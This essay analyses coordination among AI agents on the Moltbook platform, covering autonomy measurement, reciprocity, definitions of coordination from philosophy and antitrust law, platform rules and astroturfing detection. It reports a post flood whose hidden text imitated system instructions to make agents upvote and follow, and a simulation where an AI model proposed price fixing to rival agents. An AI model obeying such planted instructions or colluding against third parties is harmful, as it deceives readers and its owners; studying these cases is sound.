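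OpenClaw's wake-up timer is called a "heartbeat". Li assumed it goes off every four hours or more, and reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person would post at irregular times. He measured regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 4 and 4 hours give a CoV of 0, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give a CoV of about 1.3.

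Li's data covered 55,932 agents, of which 9,838 had posted at least five times, enough to classify.

| CoV | Li's interpretation | Share of classifiable agents |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The trouble with this reading is that the timer makes an agent check the site, and the agent then decides whether to post. Suppose an agent wakes every T hours and posts with probability p each time, independently of what it did before. The average gap is T/p and the standard deviation is T√(1−p)/p, so

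CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts half the times it wakes has a CoV of about 0.71, which Li would call unclear. Its CoV falls below 0.5 only if it posts more than three quarters of the times it wakes. An agent that is selective about when it posts will therefore look less autonomous than one that posts every time it wakes.

This simple model never gives a CoV above 1, but ordinary interruptions can produce one. Moltbook went offline for two or three days while it fixed the security flaw. An agent that posts exactly every four hours might have 20 four-hour gaps and one 68-hour gap caused by the outage. If the calculation includes the long gap, the CoV is about 1.9 and the agent counts as human-influenced. A computer that is switched off at night, a usage limit or a busy news day could have a similar effect.

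Regular timing isn't good evidence of autonomy either, because anyone can schedule a script. The agents that Li classified as autonomous made a median of 11.3 posts a day, nearly twice the six they would make if they ran every four hours and posted once each time. Some may have had a faster timer, but others could have been scripts whose owners had decided every word.

### The shutdown as a test

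Li had no list of agents known to be under human control, so he used the outage to check his method. Moltbook had reset every agent's login when it came back on 3 February, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours, 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concluded that people had brought their own agents back first.

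This is a clever use of an accident, but it tests how attentive owners are, which is slightly different from whether they write their agents' posts. If every owner has to log in again, the agents with attentive owners return first. An attentive owner may well write an agent's posts, or may just reconnect it and let it run.

Li also seems to count opposite results as support. He reports that human-influenced agents returned first, but also that the autonomous share rose from 9.2 per cent before the shutdown to 47.9 per cent over 3–6 February. He explains the rise by saying that agents on timers resumed before their human operators did. The first hours could differ from the following days, but his two explanations conflict over who had to reconnect.

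The dates of the outage are also uncertain. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but his start and end times are about 68 hours apart. Price and colleagues recorded 7,899 posts on 2 February, when the site was down according to Li's dates. Until someone reconciles these records, the outage is an unreliable basis for the classification.

Two other checks did not support the method. Neither the content of posts nor the characteristics of their owners' accounts was significantly associated with timing. Li takes this to mean that each measures a different aspect of human influence. That is possible, but it is also what one would expect if timing were a poor measure of human influence.

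His best-known finding is that none of six viral themes, including a lobster religion and manifestos against humanity, started with a clearly autonomous agent. But he could classify the timing of only four of the first posters. Since 15.3 per cent of classifiable agents counted as autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous agent about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). People may well have started these themes, but the first posters' timing is weak evidence for it. The 54.8 per cent is best read as the share of frequent posters with irregular timing.

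### A few operators with a lot of accounts

Timing is stronger evidence of coordination when it links accounts to each other. Li found four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone, that wrote 131,399 comments between them, almost all on 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, and three quarters of the gaps were under a minute. They mostly chose new posts with few upvotes, where an early comment would be easy to see.

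Li attributes all four accounts to one operator running a script. He admits that their comments were more varied than usual, which doesn't fit this explanation neatly, though a script with many different prompts could account for it. One operator is still the most likely explanation, since four people acting separately would be unlikely to follow each other across 877 posts, commenting seconds apart.

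The four accounts wrote 131,399 of the comments in Li's main count, or 32.4 per cent. His full collection held only 11.6 per cent of the 3.86 million comments that agents posted on Moltbook in those two weeks, so the four accounts' comments come to about 3.4 per cent of all comments, still a large share for four accounts. The 32.4 per cent figure is often wrongly cited as their share of all comments on Moltbook.

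*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) describes two floods of posts on 31 January from the accounts Hackerclaw and thehackerman, which one operator probably ran. The first flood contained the slogan "AI Agents United – No more humans" and reached 4,999 posts in one minute. A reader of the feed could have mistaken it for a mass movement of agents.

The second flood consisted of a friendly greeting with hidden text that imitated system instructions and told agents to upvote and follow. If it worked, agents with different owners would have amplified the same account without agreeing with it or even recognising it as an ally. 10a Labs didn't measure whether any agents obeyed. Any agent that did would have been used in someone else's campaign without its owner taking part.

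Price and colleagues found a less obvious case, a tight cluster of 14 accounts that promoted the cryptocurrency Nano in the same few submolts. Their names included XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot (XNO is Nano's trading symbol). The accounts look like a team, but public data can't show whether one promoter ran all 14 or 14 enthusiasts each built one.

### Agents that rarely answer each other

If agents were forming alliances, they would presumably return each other's support. Price and colleagues drew a link from each commenter to the author of the post, and found that only about 1 per cent of links were returned. Li found 1.09 per cent, and gives 20 to 30 per cent as typical of human social networks. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, also found low reciprocity in a snapshot taken about five days after the launch.

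Reciprocity was low partly because accounts were active so briefly. In Price and colleagues' data, the median time between an account's first and last action was two and a half minutes, and 46 per cent of accounts acted only once, so they couldn't reciprocate. The researchers could also see at most 100 comments per post and no replies to comments, so they missed some exchanges. But low reciprocity appears in several datasets with different gaps, which makes it one of the firmer findings about Moltbook.

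Conversations on Moltbook were shallow. Dube and colleagues found that 94.7 per cent of comments replied directly to the original post, 5.2 per cent replied to one of those comments, and fewer than one in a thousand went any deeper. Agents mostly met through the feed. In Li's data, 85.9 per cent of first contacts between two agents happened on a post with fewer than ten upvotes, and only 0.8 per cent came from a mention.

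Some pairs of agents have lasting relationships that the averages would hide. Mukherjee and colleagues list two agents, moltalphahk and ahmiao, that replied to each other 137 and 123 times across more than 100 posts. The list doesn't show whether they were supporting each other, arguing or caught in a loop.

The findings count against stable partnerships between agents, but they don't rule out amplification, which doesn't require agents to reply to each other or return support. Fifty agents that had never interacted could still amplify the same post and then leave.

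### Did reading each other change them?

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied whether taking part in Moltbook changed what agents wrote later. They compared posts by meaning, much as Jiang and colleagues did with models' answers, to see whether an agent's posts moved towards or away from something it had encountered.

One test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on a post with the 20 it wrote afterward, to see whether the later ones were closer in meaning to the post it had commented on. On average, the similarity did not change. Replacing the post it had commented on with a random one from the same day gave much the same results.

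Another test looked at votes. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out the three with the highest scores and the three with the lowest, and checked whether its next ten posts moved towards the successful ones and away from the failures. They combined the two movements into one number:

net progress = increase in distance from low-scoring posts − increase in distance from high-scoring posts

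A positive number would mean the agent was giving the crowd more of what it liked. The numbers centred on zero and were almost the same when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. Given the doubts about Moltbook's vote totals, the agents may have had little signal to learn from.

Both tests apply only to agents that post often. In Price and colleagues' data, only 1.5 per cent of the accounts that posted did so more than ten times in twelve days. The results therefore describe a small minority, which may include many scripts that never read anything. The tests also measure only an agent's later posts, not its comments in other agents' threads. If an agent defended a stranger in the comments and then went back to posting about its usual subject, the tests would detect no influence.

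That would also reconcile these results with the wiki study, where agents copied wording they could see as they wrote. An agent can imitate the text it is reading without that text affecting its next post.

### What an agent has in front of it

Dube and colleagues explain how this could happen by looking at how OpenClaw assembles the text that a model receives. In one agent, Corvus, they counted about 25,300 tokens (the word fragments that models read) before any post from the feed was added: system instructions, tool descriptions, persona files, notes and records of earlier activity. A typical 200-token post made up less than 0.8 per cent of the total.

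The share of text doesn't reliably show how much influence it has, because one sentence can override pages of background. A short message from Rathbun's operator may have been enough to change the agent's tone. Findings about what the fixed text contains and what happens to the rest are more useful.

The fixed text includes the checklist that agents fetch from Moltbook, which instructs them to "upvote generously", leave thoughtful comments and put engagement ahead of writing new posts. These shared instructions would lead agents with different owners to support each other's posts, which would look like solidarity from outside. In a dispute on another site, the same agents might support each other much less.

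By default, OpenClaw saves nothing from the feed, so an agent doesn't remember who supported it last week. Agents are therefore unlikely to return support, which fits the low reciprocity, though an agent could choose to keep a list of allies in its notes.

The instructions may also be why so many comments have little substance. Dube and colleagues classified 47.9 per cent of comments as mostly greetings, promotion or stock responses, though they did not check these categories separately against human judgment. Such comments make a post look popular but are not evidence that anyone considered its argument.

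This explanation rests on one agent's files and a match between those files and what agents wrote. A direct test would remove "upvote generously" from the instructions of half the agents and check whether they voted less. Moltbook could easily have run this test, but outside researchers cannot.

### One owner, many agents

All counts on Moltbook are of accounts, and nobody outside the company knows how many people control them. According to Li, the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed, an average of 88 each. An episode in MoltGraph requires only five agents, so the average owner could stage one alone.

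Ownership of the agents that posted looks less concentrated. Mukherjee and colleagues linked their 11,874 agents to 9,019 handles on X, and no handle except Schlicht's had more than four agents. But one person can open several X accounts, and someone planning a campaign has good reason to. In Li's data, 39 per cent of comments had no author name, so even the accounts that posted them are unknown.

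The meaning of each finding depends on whether the agents share an owner. A burst of activity from nine agents could be nine owners' agents reacting to a good post, or one owner triggering all nine. Two accounts that constantly reply to each other could be allies or one person's test. Shared ownership can also distort the evidence that agents don't influence each other, because an owner who runs fifty agents from fixed scripts adds fifty accounts that never respond to anyone.

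Moltbook shows that many accounts can gather around a post within minutes, and that one operator with a few accounts can produce a large part of what others read. Agents with separate owners probably did amplify each other's posts, since the site instructed them to and the feed showed them the same posts. But no study has documented a group of agents known to have different owners choosing to back one another in a dispute. Identifying such a group would require ownership and voting records that only the company holds.

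## When correlated advocacy counts as coordination

Whether the agents' support for each other on Moltbook counts as coordination depends on the definition. People use the word for a statistical link between agents' actions, for agents responding to one another, for a shared intention or agreement, and for anything that misleads the public about how much support a position has. The definition a platform chooses determines which agents it can accuse of coordination and what evidence it needs.

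### A statistical link

In the broadest sense, agents coordinate whenever one agent's action helps to predict another's. Suppose half of all models back a rejected contributor 90 per cent of the time, and the other half 10 per cent of the time. Two agents run on the same model, but an observer doesn't know which kind it is. Each agent backs the contributor half the time, so if their choices were independent, both would do so 25 per cent of the time. The actual figure is 41 per cent (half of 0.9² plus half of 0.1²).

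An observer can apply this standard to the public record without knowing who owns the agents or what their notes contain. It also helps readers estimate the effective number of independent voices, which is what they most need to know. That number depends on how correlated the agents are, whatever the cause.

The result of a test based on statistical dependence changes with what the observer knows. If the observer learns that both agents run on a model that leans towards the contributor, each agent has a 90 per cent chance of backing the contributor, and the chance that both do is exactly 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. The two comments are now statistically independent, so the first no longer helps to predict the second, although neither agent has done anything different. That is fine for a measure of evidence but a poor basis for accusing the agents of coordination. Dependence also arises without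 coordination, as it does between the readings of two thermometers in the same room.

### Responding to one another

A narrower standard counts agents as coordinating only if each would have acted differently had the others done so, or had it expected them to. This excludes the thermometers. An operator can, in principle, test for this dependence by rerunning an agent with the other comments hidden. If it writes the same thing, it was not responding to them.

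This definition is closer to ordinary usage, and it identifies something a platform can interrupt. Hiding early comments would stop agents from copying them but would not change a shared starting point. Agreement that depends on agents responding to each other is also easier to break. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), for example, increasing the number of pricing agents from two to five prevented tacit coordination.

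Agents can respond to each other without seeing each other. In the matching tests by Ballestero and colleagues, copies of a model agreed more often when agreement earned a reward, even though neither saw the other's answer. Each copy was adjusting to the answer it expected the other to give.

Response alone is still too broad a criterion, because two agents in a bitter argument respond to each other constantly. Tacit coordination also requires a common result, and the clearest sign of one is that agents complement each other's contributions instead of repeating them.

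### Testing for complementary roles

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (ICLR 2026), tried to measure this difference between repeating and complementing. The paper uses information theory, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

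Suppose two sources, X₁ and X₂, both carry information about a target, T. The total splits into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; T) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundancy + synergy

Unique information comes from only one source. Redundancy is information that either source could supply alone, and synergy is information available only from both together. A hallway light with a switch at each end shows synergy. The light is on when the switches are in different positions, so knowing the position of one switch gives no information about whether the light is on, but knowing both is enough to tell.

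| Sources | First alone | Second alone | Both together | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reports of one coin toss | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Two switches for one light | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

Riedl looked for synergy in a guessing game for ten agents. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They don't see each other's guesses or know how many players there are.

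Riedl (2026), in a plain-language summary of the work, gives the example of ten agents whose guesses must add up to 55. If they all guess 5, the total is too low at 50, and if they all guess 6, it is too high at 60. Agents that all follow the same sensible strategy will swing between the two forever. To reach 55, some have to guess higher than others.

The analysis begins by subtracting an equal share of the target from each guess. With a target of 55, the equal share is 5.5, so a guess of 9 becomes +3.5. Riedl then sorted these numbers into high and low and calculated three things:

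- For each pair of agents, how much synergy their current moves carry about the pair's next moves.
- For the whole group, whether its current error predicts its next error better than the separate agents do.
- For each set of three agents, how well their current moves predict the group's next error, and whether three do better than the best two.

Such scores can be above zero by chance, so Riedl recalculated them on scrambled records. One method swapped guesses between agents within a round, which destroys any lasting roles. Another moved blocks of rounds around, which destroys the timing.

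The whole-group score shows why agents that merely repeat each other do badly. If V is the group's error and X₁ to Xₙ are the agents' moves, the score is

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)]

Suppose ten agents always make the same move, and that move and the group's current error each carry the same one bit of information about the group's next error. The whole-group score starts with the one bit from the current error and subtracts one bit for each agent, giving 1 − 10 = −9. The pairwise measure gives two identical agents a synergy of zero, because the second adds no information to the first. Riedl warns that redundancy can push the whole-group score below zero even when there is some real synergy.

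The main experiment used GPT-4.1 and 200 groups for each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt, which Riedl calls "theory of mind", kept the persona and added an instruction to consider what others might guess and to complement them.

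All three kinds of group won about equally often. But with the theory-of-mind prompt, three agents' moves predicted the group's next error far better than in the scrambled records, while with the other two prompts they predicted it no better than chance. Personas gave agents more distinct and lasting roles, and the theory-of-mind prompt strengthened these roles. Riedl concludes that a prompt can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group.

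The evidence for synergy is less consistent. On the pairwise measure, 37 per cent of the plain groups and 44 per cent of the persona groups showed significant synergy, but only 18 per cent of the theory-of-mind groups did. Riedl attributes the lower figure to these agents settling on a common scheme, which made the group predictable but its members partly redundant. The theory-of-mind groups were the only ones to pass the synergy test when Riedl sorted moves into three levels and subtracted what independent midpoint guessers would have done, but the only ones to fail with a simpler correction for trends over time. The claim that agents took on stable roles and moved together is therefore better supported than any ranking of the groups by synergy.

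The game shows that agents can adjust to a total without being able to identify any contributor. They could respond to a vote count in the same way. But the measure needs many rounds from the same agents and a clear target, and a thread in which each agent comments once has neither. A low score also wouldn't rule out coordination, because a sponsor who pastes one message into twenty accounts produces almost pure redundancy, which scores low.

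### Shared intentions

Many philosophers think acting together requires more than fitting one's behaviour to other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes John Searle's example of people scattered about a park who run to a central shelter when it starts to rain, and a dance company that makes exactly the same movements as a performance. Only the dancers are doing something together, and Searle attributes the difference to their intentions. Each dancer runs as part of something "we" are doing, while each person escaping the rain just wants to stay dry.

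Agents with a shared starting point are like the picnickers. The closed pull request is the rain, and they all run the same way.

In Michael Bratman's more detailed account, two people share an intention to paint a house only if each intends that they paint it together. Each must also intend that their plans fit, which they can't if one insists on green and the other on purple, and must treat the other's plans as a reason to adjust their own. An agent would come close to this if its notes contained a plan to work with Rathbun to get the code merged, and to leave the speed argument to Rathbun because Rathbun was already making it. Rathbun would also need a matching plan.

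Agents can each believe that the others are working towards the same end without coordinating. Searle imagines business graduates who have all learned from Adam Smith that selfishness benefits humanity. Each sets out to get rich, expecting the others to do the same and everyone to gain. They share an aim and know it, but they aren't cooperating. The same would be true of twenty agents that each complain about their own rejected code and expect the complaints to help agents in general.

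David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) sets a less demanding standard. Lewis built on David Hume, who gave the example of two men who row a boat in time without ever agreeing to (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Convention*, 2007). For Lewis, a pattern of behaviour is a convention if people follow it, expect others to follow it, and prefer to follow it as long as the others do. Another pattern must also have been possible, and everyone must know all this about everyone else. Driving on the right is a convention because drivers would want to switch to the left if they expected everyone else to drive there.

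Most opinions fail that last test. An agent whose persona values fairness has reason to call the closure unfair even if it expects every other agent to defend the closure. Agents could, however, settle by convention how to campaign, such as which thread to gather in, which slogan to use, or which emoji marks an ally. So agents could hold the same position for independent reasons and still coordinate their tactics.

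One argument for requiring intention is that it helps people predict whether the advocacy will persist. Unconnected complaints may stop when their cause goes away, but a joint plan is more likely to survive a setback because its members will look for another way to carry it out. Intention also matters for blame, since few people would punish picnickers for crowding a shelter without planning it together.

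Agents sometimes leave written evidence of a plan. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a simulated business in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". But the operator holds such notes, and a platform usually can't see them. Whether a language model has intentions in Bratman's sense is also an open question.

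Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, avoid this problem by looking only at behaviour. They count a group as one agent if they can predict what it does by treating it as rational and goal-directed. One example is a learning program with two parts. The first picks actions that the second will score highly, and the second adjusts its scores to match the real reward. Together they behave as if they were pursuing the real reward, although neither part aims for it.

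Applied loosely, this approach would count everything as an agent, because any behaviour is rational for someone who doesn't care what happens. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore exclude cases where behaviour never changes with the circumstances. If the maintainers in a thread offered to reconsider once somebody supplied a benchmark, a group that behaved as one agent would have one member run it while the others waited. If all twenty members ran it or repeated their complaint about fairness, treating them as twenty individuals would predict their behaviour better than treating them as one agent.

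### Parallel conduct in competition law

American courts have faced a similar problem for decades. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Competitors who charge the same high price break this law only if they agreed to do so.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell v Twombly* (2007) is the leading case on what a plaintiff must allege. The plaintiffs accused large telephone companies of keeping newcomers out of their local markets and agreeing to stay out of each other's. The Court ruled 7–2 that the complaint had to put the companies' parallel conduct in a context suggesting an earlier agreement, and that describing the conduct and asserting a conspiracy was not enough.

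Lawyers use the term "plus factors" for the facts that supply this context. Faegre Drinker, a law firm, describes them as "facts that tend to exclude independent action as an explanation". The Federalist Society, a lawyers' association, gives the example of conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals had agreed to do the same.

A later case over memory chips shows how much parallel conduct courts will tolerate. According to the law firm Severson & Werson, Samsung slowed the growth of its production when prices were falling, and its two smaller competitors followed a month later. The plaintiffs offered eight plus factors. The court found that only one even slightly suggested conspiracy, and that the rest looked like two companies following the market leader. The equivalent in a thread would be agents copying another agent.

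The self-interest test only partly applies to agents, because a supportive vote is rarely against an agent's interest. It would be stronger evidence of coordination if an agent withdrew its own competing code so that another agent's could succeed, or waited to comment until a particular account had posted. Signs that agents had access to each other's unpublished plans would be stronger evidence still.

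Shared information of that kind was central to *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, which the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided on 29 July 2026. Guests accused Atlantic City casino-hotels of fixing room prices through Cendyn's Rainmaker program. According to Baker McKenzie's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026), the guests alleged that the hotels fed current, non-public prices and occupancy figures into the program and received recommendations based on them. PYMNTS reports that the hotels allegedly followed these recommendations about 90 per cent of the time.

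Lawyers call this kind of arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which Cendyn would be the hub and each hotel a spoke. Foley & Lardner's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel Casinos* (2026) explains that the lower court had dismissed the case because it saw no rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels to use the hub. The Third Circuit found the allegations plausible enough for the case to proceed, but did not decide whether they were true or whether the software was illegal.

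A year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had rejected a similar claim about Cendyn's software in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. According to Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026), the cases differ because the earlier complaint did not allege that the hotels exchanged confidential prices through the program, and their licences did not oblige them to charge any particular rate. Holland & Knight (2026) see a consensus forming around that distinction. A claim that competitors agreed can go forward if they pool private data in a program that recommends prices, but probably not if they only use the same program.

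California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, lowered the pleading standard under the state's main antitrust law, so a complaint doesn't have to include facts that tend to exclude independent action.

Agents that run on the same model look more like the hotels in *Gibson*, because they share a supplier but the model doesn't ordinarily pass one operator's private notes to another. A service that collected agents' unpublished plans and recommended which thread each should support would be closer to the Atlantic City case, particularly if the agents nearly always followed its advice.

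### Judging by the effect

Louis Kaplow, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the search for an agreement is misguided. In *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013), he argued that customers pay the same high price whether or not the sellers talked to each other. Looking for communication may even lead courts to the less harmful cases. Sellers who can keep prices high without talking are probably in markets where high prices are easiest to sustain, while those who have to meet secretly may be struggling to keep prices up.

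The usual reply goes back to Donald Turner, another Harvard law professor, who asked in 1962 what a court could order such sellers to do. A seller can't sensibly obey an order to ignore its rivals' prices the way it can obey an order to stop meeting them, and judges who set prices themselves become regulators. Kaplow answers that fines can discourage coordinated high prices without any such order. But a court imposing fines would still have to distinguish coordinated high prices from prices that are high for other reasons, and a mistake would punish ordinary business.

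Some AI researchers side with Kaplow in defining collusion. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reviews a definition by Foxabbott and colleagues, who start from the usual three elements: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit at someone else's expense. They drop the first two because the victim is harmed either way, and because they don't want to assume that artificial systems have intentions. Under the resulting definition, agents collude if they act to benefit jointly at a victim's expense.

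The same reasoning applies to readers of a thread. If twenty comments amount to fewer than two independent opinions, a reader who takes them for twenty is equally misled whether the agents copied each other, took orders or run on the same model. *Shared Agency* discusses a simpler case, in which many people damage the environment while pursuing their own projects. Nobody intends the damage, and philosophers disagree about whether the polluters did it together, but the damage is the same whichever view is right.

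If a platform judges advocacy only by its effect, though, it can mistake honest agreement for an offence. Twenty people who each read the project's policy and conclude that it is unfair can sway readers as much as twenty agents can. To tell the two cases apart, the platform has to compare how much support readers perceive with how many independent opinions exist, which depends on how correlated the opinions are.

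Turner's objection is also weaker on a website than in court. It would be unreasonable to order an owner to change their agent's position because nineteen other agents hold it. But a platform can change how it displays comments or counts votes without accusing anyone, and the effect on readers is enough to justify doing so. Banning an account or publicly accusing its owner should require more, such as evidence of deception, a hidden sponsor or an agreement.

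### What platforms prohibit

The large platforms mostly combine these ideas, and their rules put different weight on deception.

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* describes inauthentic behaviour as deception through a network of inauthentic accounts, pages or groups controlled by the same person or people. It becomes coordinated inauthentic behaviour when "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or appear authentic. Twenty openly labelled agents with twenty real owners would not fit this description, because they would have neither a common controller nor false identities. Meta might still refuse them accounts under other rules.

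Meta's policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour now focuses less on effects. Earlier versions defined the behaviour as multiple accounts or pages "working in concert", with fake accounts central to the operation, and also prohibited misleading people about how popular something was. The current version refers to deception about the identity or origin of an audience or of whoever an account represents, and no longer lists popularity. Independent agents that make a fringe complaint look widely shared are therefore further outside the policy than before.

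X's *Authenticity* (2025) prohibits "coordinated inauthentic activity that artificially influences conversations or disrupts X". Most of its examples involve one person with several accounts, and the policy explicitly allows people to coordinate authentically in support of a cause. Labelled agents with separate owners could probably argue for the same position, but X prohibits trading likes, even between accounts with different owners. X also prohibits using automation to engage with posts in order to draw attention to accounts, websites or initiatives. In its developer guidance, X describes automatic replies to anyone who mentions a keyword as an "unsolicited interaction". An agent that searches for disputes to join could therefore break these rules without coordinating with any other agent.

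Reddit's rule depends least on deception. Its *Disrupting Communities* policy lists coordinated voting by "an organized group of people (or bots)" among the things that may violate it, so labelling the bots wouldn't exempt them. Agents that never arranged to vote together are not obviously an organised group. But Reddit also lists the use of "any automation to manipulate vote counts", and every vote an agent casts is automated. Whether the agents broke the rule would then depend on whether voting the way their model inclines them to counts as manipulation, which the policy's examples don't settle.

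### Twenty agents with twenty owners

Suppose a project closes a code change because an agent wrote it. Twenty agents, each with a different owner and a visible label, post that the closure is unfair. The thread would look much the same to a reader in each of the following four versions.

In the shared-starting-point version, all twenty agents run on the same model with OpenClaw's default persona. Their timers go off together, and each writes its comment before it can read the others.

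In the copying version, the agents run on different models, and half of them would have sided with the maintainers if asked separately. The first three to comment happen to object, and the rest read those objections and repeat them.

In the tacit-coordination version, every agent wants the decision reversed and, without exchanging plans with the others, reads the thread to see what is missing. One raises fairness, another answers the point about reviewers' time, and others endorse the complaint briefly because the main arguments are already there.

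In the central-direction version, a company that sells coding agents pays each owner to add a paragraph to their agent's persona. The owners don't know about each other, and the agents post without reading the thread.

| | Statistical link | Response to each other | Shared intention | Misleading effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Copying | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
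| Tacit coordination | Yes | Yes | Only if each agent means its plans to fit the others' | Yes |
| Central direction | Yes | No | No, unless the owners know of each other | Yes |

The "yes" answers in the last column rest on the assumption that readers take the comments for twenty independent opinions. If the label also named the model, readers might discount the first version correctly and be misled less. Copying would still be misleading, because half of those agents held the opposite view until they read the thread.

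The statistical link and the effect help in deciding how much weight twenty comments deserve, but they are nearly useless for deciding what to do about the accounts because they don't distinguish between any of the four versions. Checking for a response separates copying and tacit coordination from the other two. Distinguishing copying from tacit coordination also requires asking whether the agents' different contributions served a common result, which is roughly what Riedl's measure tests.

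Most people would call the paid campaign the clearest case of coordination, even though the agents never respond to each other and the owners, who each made a private deal, share no intention. A court applying the lower court's reasoning in *Cornish-Adebiyi* would see a hub and twenty spokes with no rim, meaning no agreement among the owners. A rim would start to appear if the owners knew that the company was paying the others too and took part on that basis. Meta's definition might not cover the campaign either, because each account has a real owner and an accurate label. The problem is that readers don't know about the sponsor, which makes the campaign astroturfing. A platform that looked only for agents influencing each other would miss it.

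## How astroturfing research finds coordinated accounts

Sponsors were paying people to pose as ordinary citizens online long before they could pay the owners of AI agents. Researchers usually can't see the payments, so they look for traits shared by accounts working for the same sponsor.

### Why hired accounts leave traces

A sponsor wants posts that look spontaneous and varied. The people it hires mostly want to get through the day's work, and the sponsor can't easily check how hard they work. So they paste the same text into several accounts, re-share whatever the sponsor picked that day, and stop posting when their shift ends. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, where "agent" means the hired person, not software.

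*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) looked for these habits in 46 campaigns. Twitter had exposed 45 of them by February 2021. South Korea's secret service ran the other around the country's 2012 election, and the same four researchers had developed their method on that campaign in *Political astroturfing on Twitter* (2020).

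The method relies on two patterns. In co-tweeting, two accounts post the same message within a minute of each other. In co-retweeting, two accounts re-share the same message within a minute of each other, and do so at least ten times. An account counts as detected if either pattern links it to any other account. In the 33 campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets, the method detected 74 per cent of the accounts on average.

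For four of the campaigns, the researchers also collected comparison groups of ordinary users who lived in the targeted countries and posted about as often. A stricter comparison group included only people using the campaign's hashtags at the time. The method caught more than 80 per cent of the accounts that the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation, ran to target Americans around the 2016 election. It flagged about 1 per cent of the comparison users.

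Campaign accounts were also most active during office hours, while ordinary users were busier in the evening. Campaign activity fell at weekends, or on Fridays for campaigns tied to countries such as Iran. But many real people post from work, so repeated messages are better evidence of coordination than posting times.

Re-sharing with no time limit produced the most false alarms because anyone can share an interesting post. Lengthening the one-minute window did little harm until it became very long. Schoch and colleagues suggest keeping the window below eight hours, since sponsors often send instructions once a day.

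The test would be circular if Twitter had found the campaigns by searching for repeated messages, because the method does the same. Schoch and colleagues have two answers. Twitter released the Iranian accounts in batches several months apart, even though accounts in different batches had been posting the same messages, and a search for repeated messages should have linked them. The South Korean account names came from the laptops of secret service staff, not from Twitter. These are good answers, but Twitter may never have detected a sponsor careful enough to avoid repetition, so the 74 per cent applies only to campaigns that were caught.

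Hired accounts don't have to agree with each other. Some of the Internet Research Agency's accounts posed as Black Lives Matter activists and others as Trump supporters, yet shared messages connected the two groups in one large network. A search for accounts with the same opinion would have missed that connection.

### From shared targets to clusters

*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general procedure for turning many kinds of trace of account activity into a co-action network. This is a graph linking accounts that repeatedly do the same thing to the same target, often within a short time. The bursts of comments that Mukherjee and colleagues counted on Moltbook are a simple example of such a trace.

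The procedure starts with a guess about what a sponsor would have its accounts do, and the guess determines which trace to collect. Pacheco and colleagues tried five on Twitter:

| Subject | Trace | What links two accounts | Links kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts that swap names | Account names | Having used the same name | All |
| Hong Kong protests | Images | Overlap in the images they posted | Strongest 1% |
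| 2018 US midterm elections | Hashtags | The same sequence of hashtags on the same day | All |
| White Helmets, a volunteer group in Syria | Re-shared tweets | Overlap in what they re-shared | Strongest 0.5% |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Posting times | Activity in the same half-hours | Strongest 0.5% |

Pacheco and colleagues designed the hashtag case to detect sponsors who use a language model to reword their messages. They reasoned that the reworded messages would probably still carry the same hashtags, because the campaign had to reach the same audience.

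A small example shows the remaining steps. Suppose four accounts, A to D, re-share some of five posts:

| | Post 1 | Post 2 | Post 3 | Post 4 | Post 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| C | ✓ | | | ✓ | ✓ |
| D | ✓ | | | ✓ | |
| Weight | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 1.39 |

The ticks link accounts to posts. The bottom row gives each post a weight, because two accounts that share something obscure have more in common than two that share something everybody shared. A common formula is

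weight = ln(number of accounts / number that shared the post)

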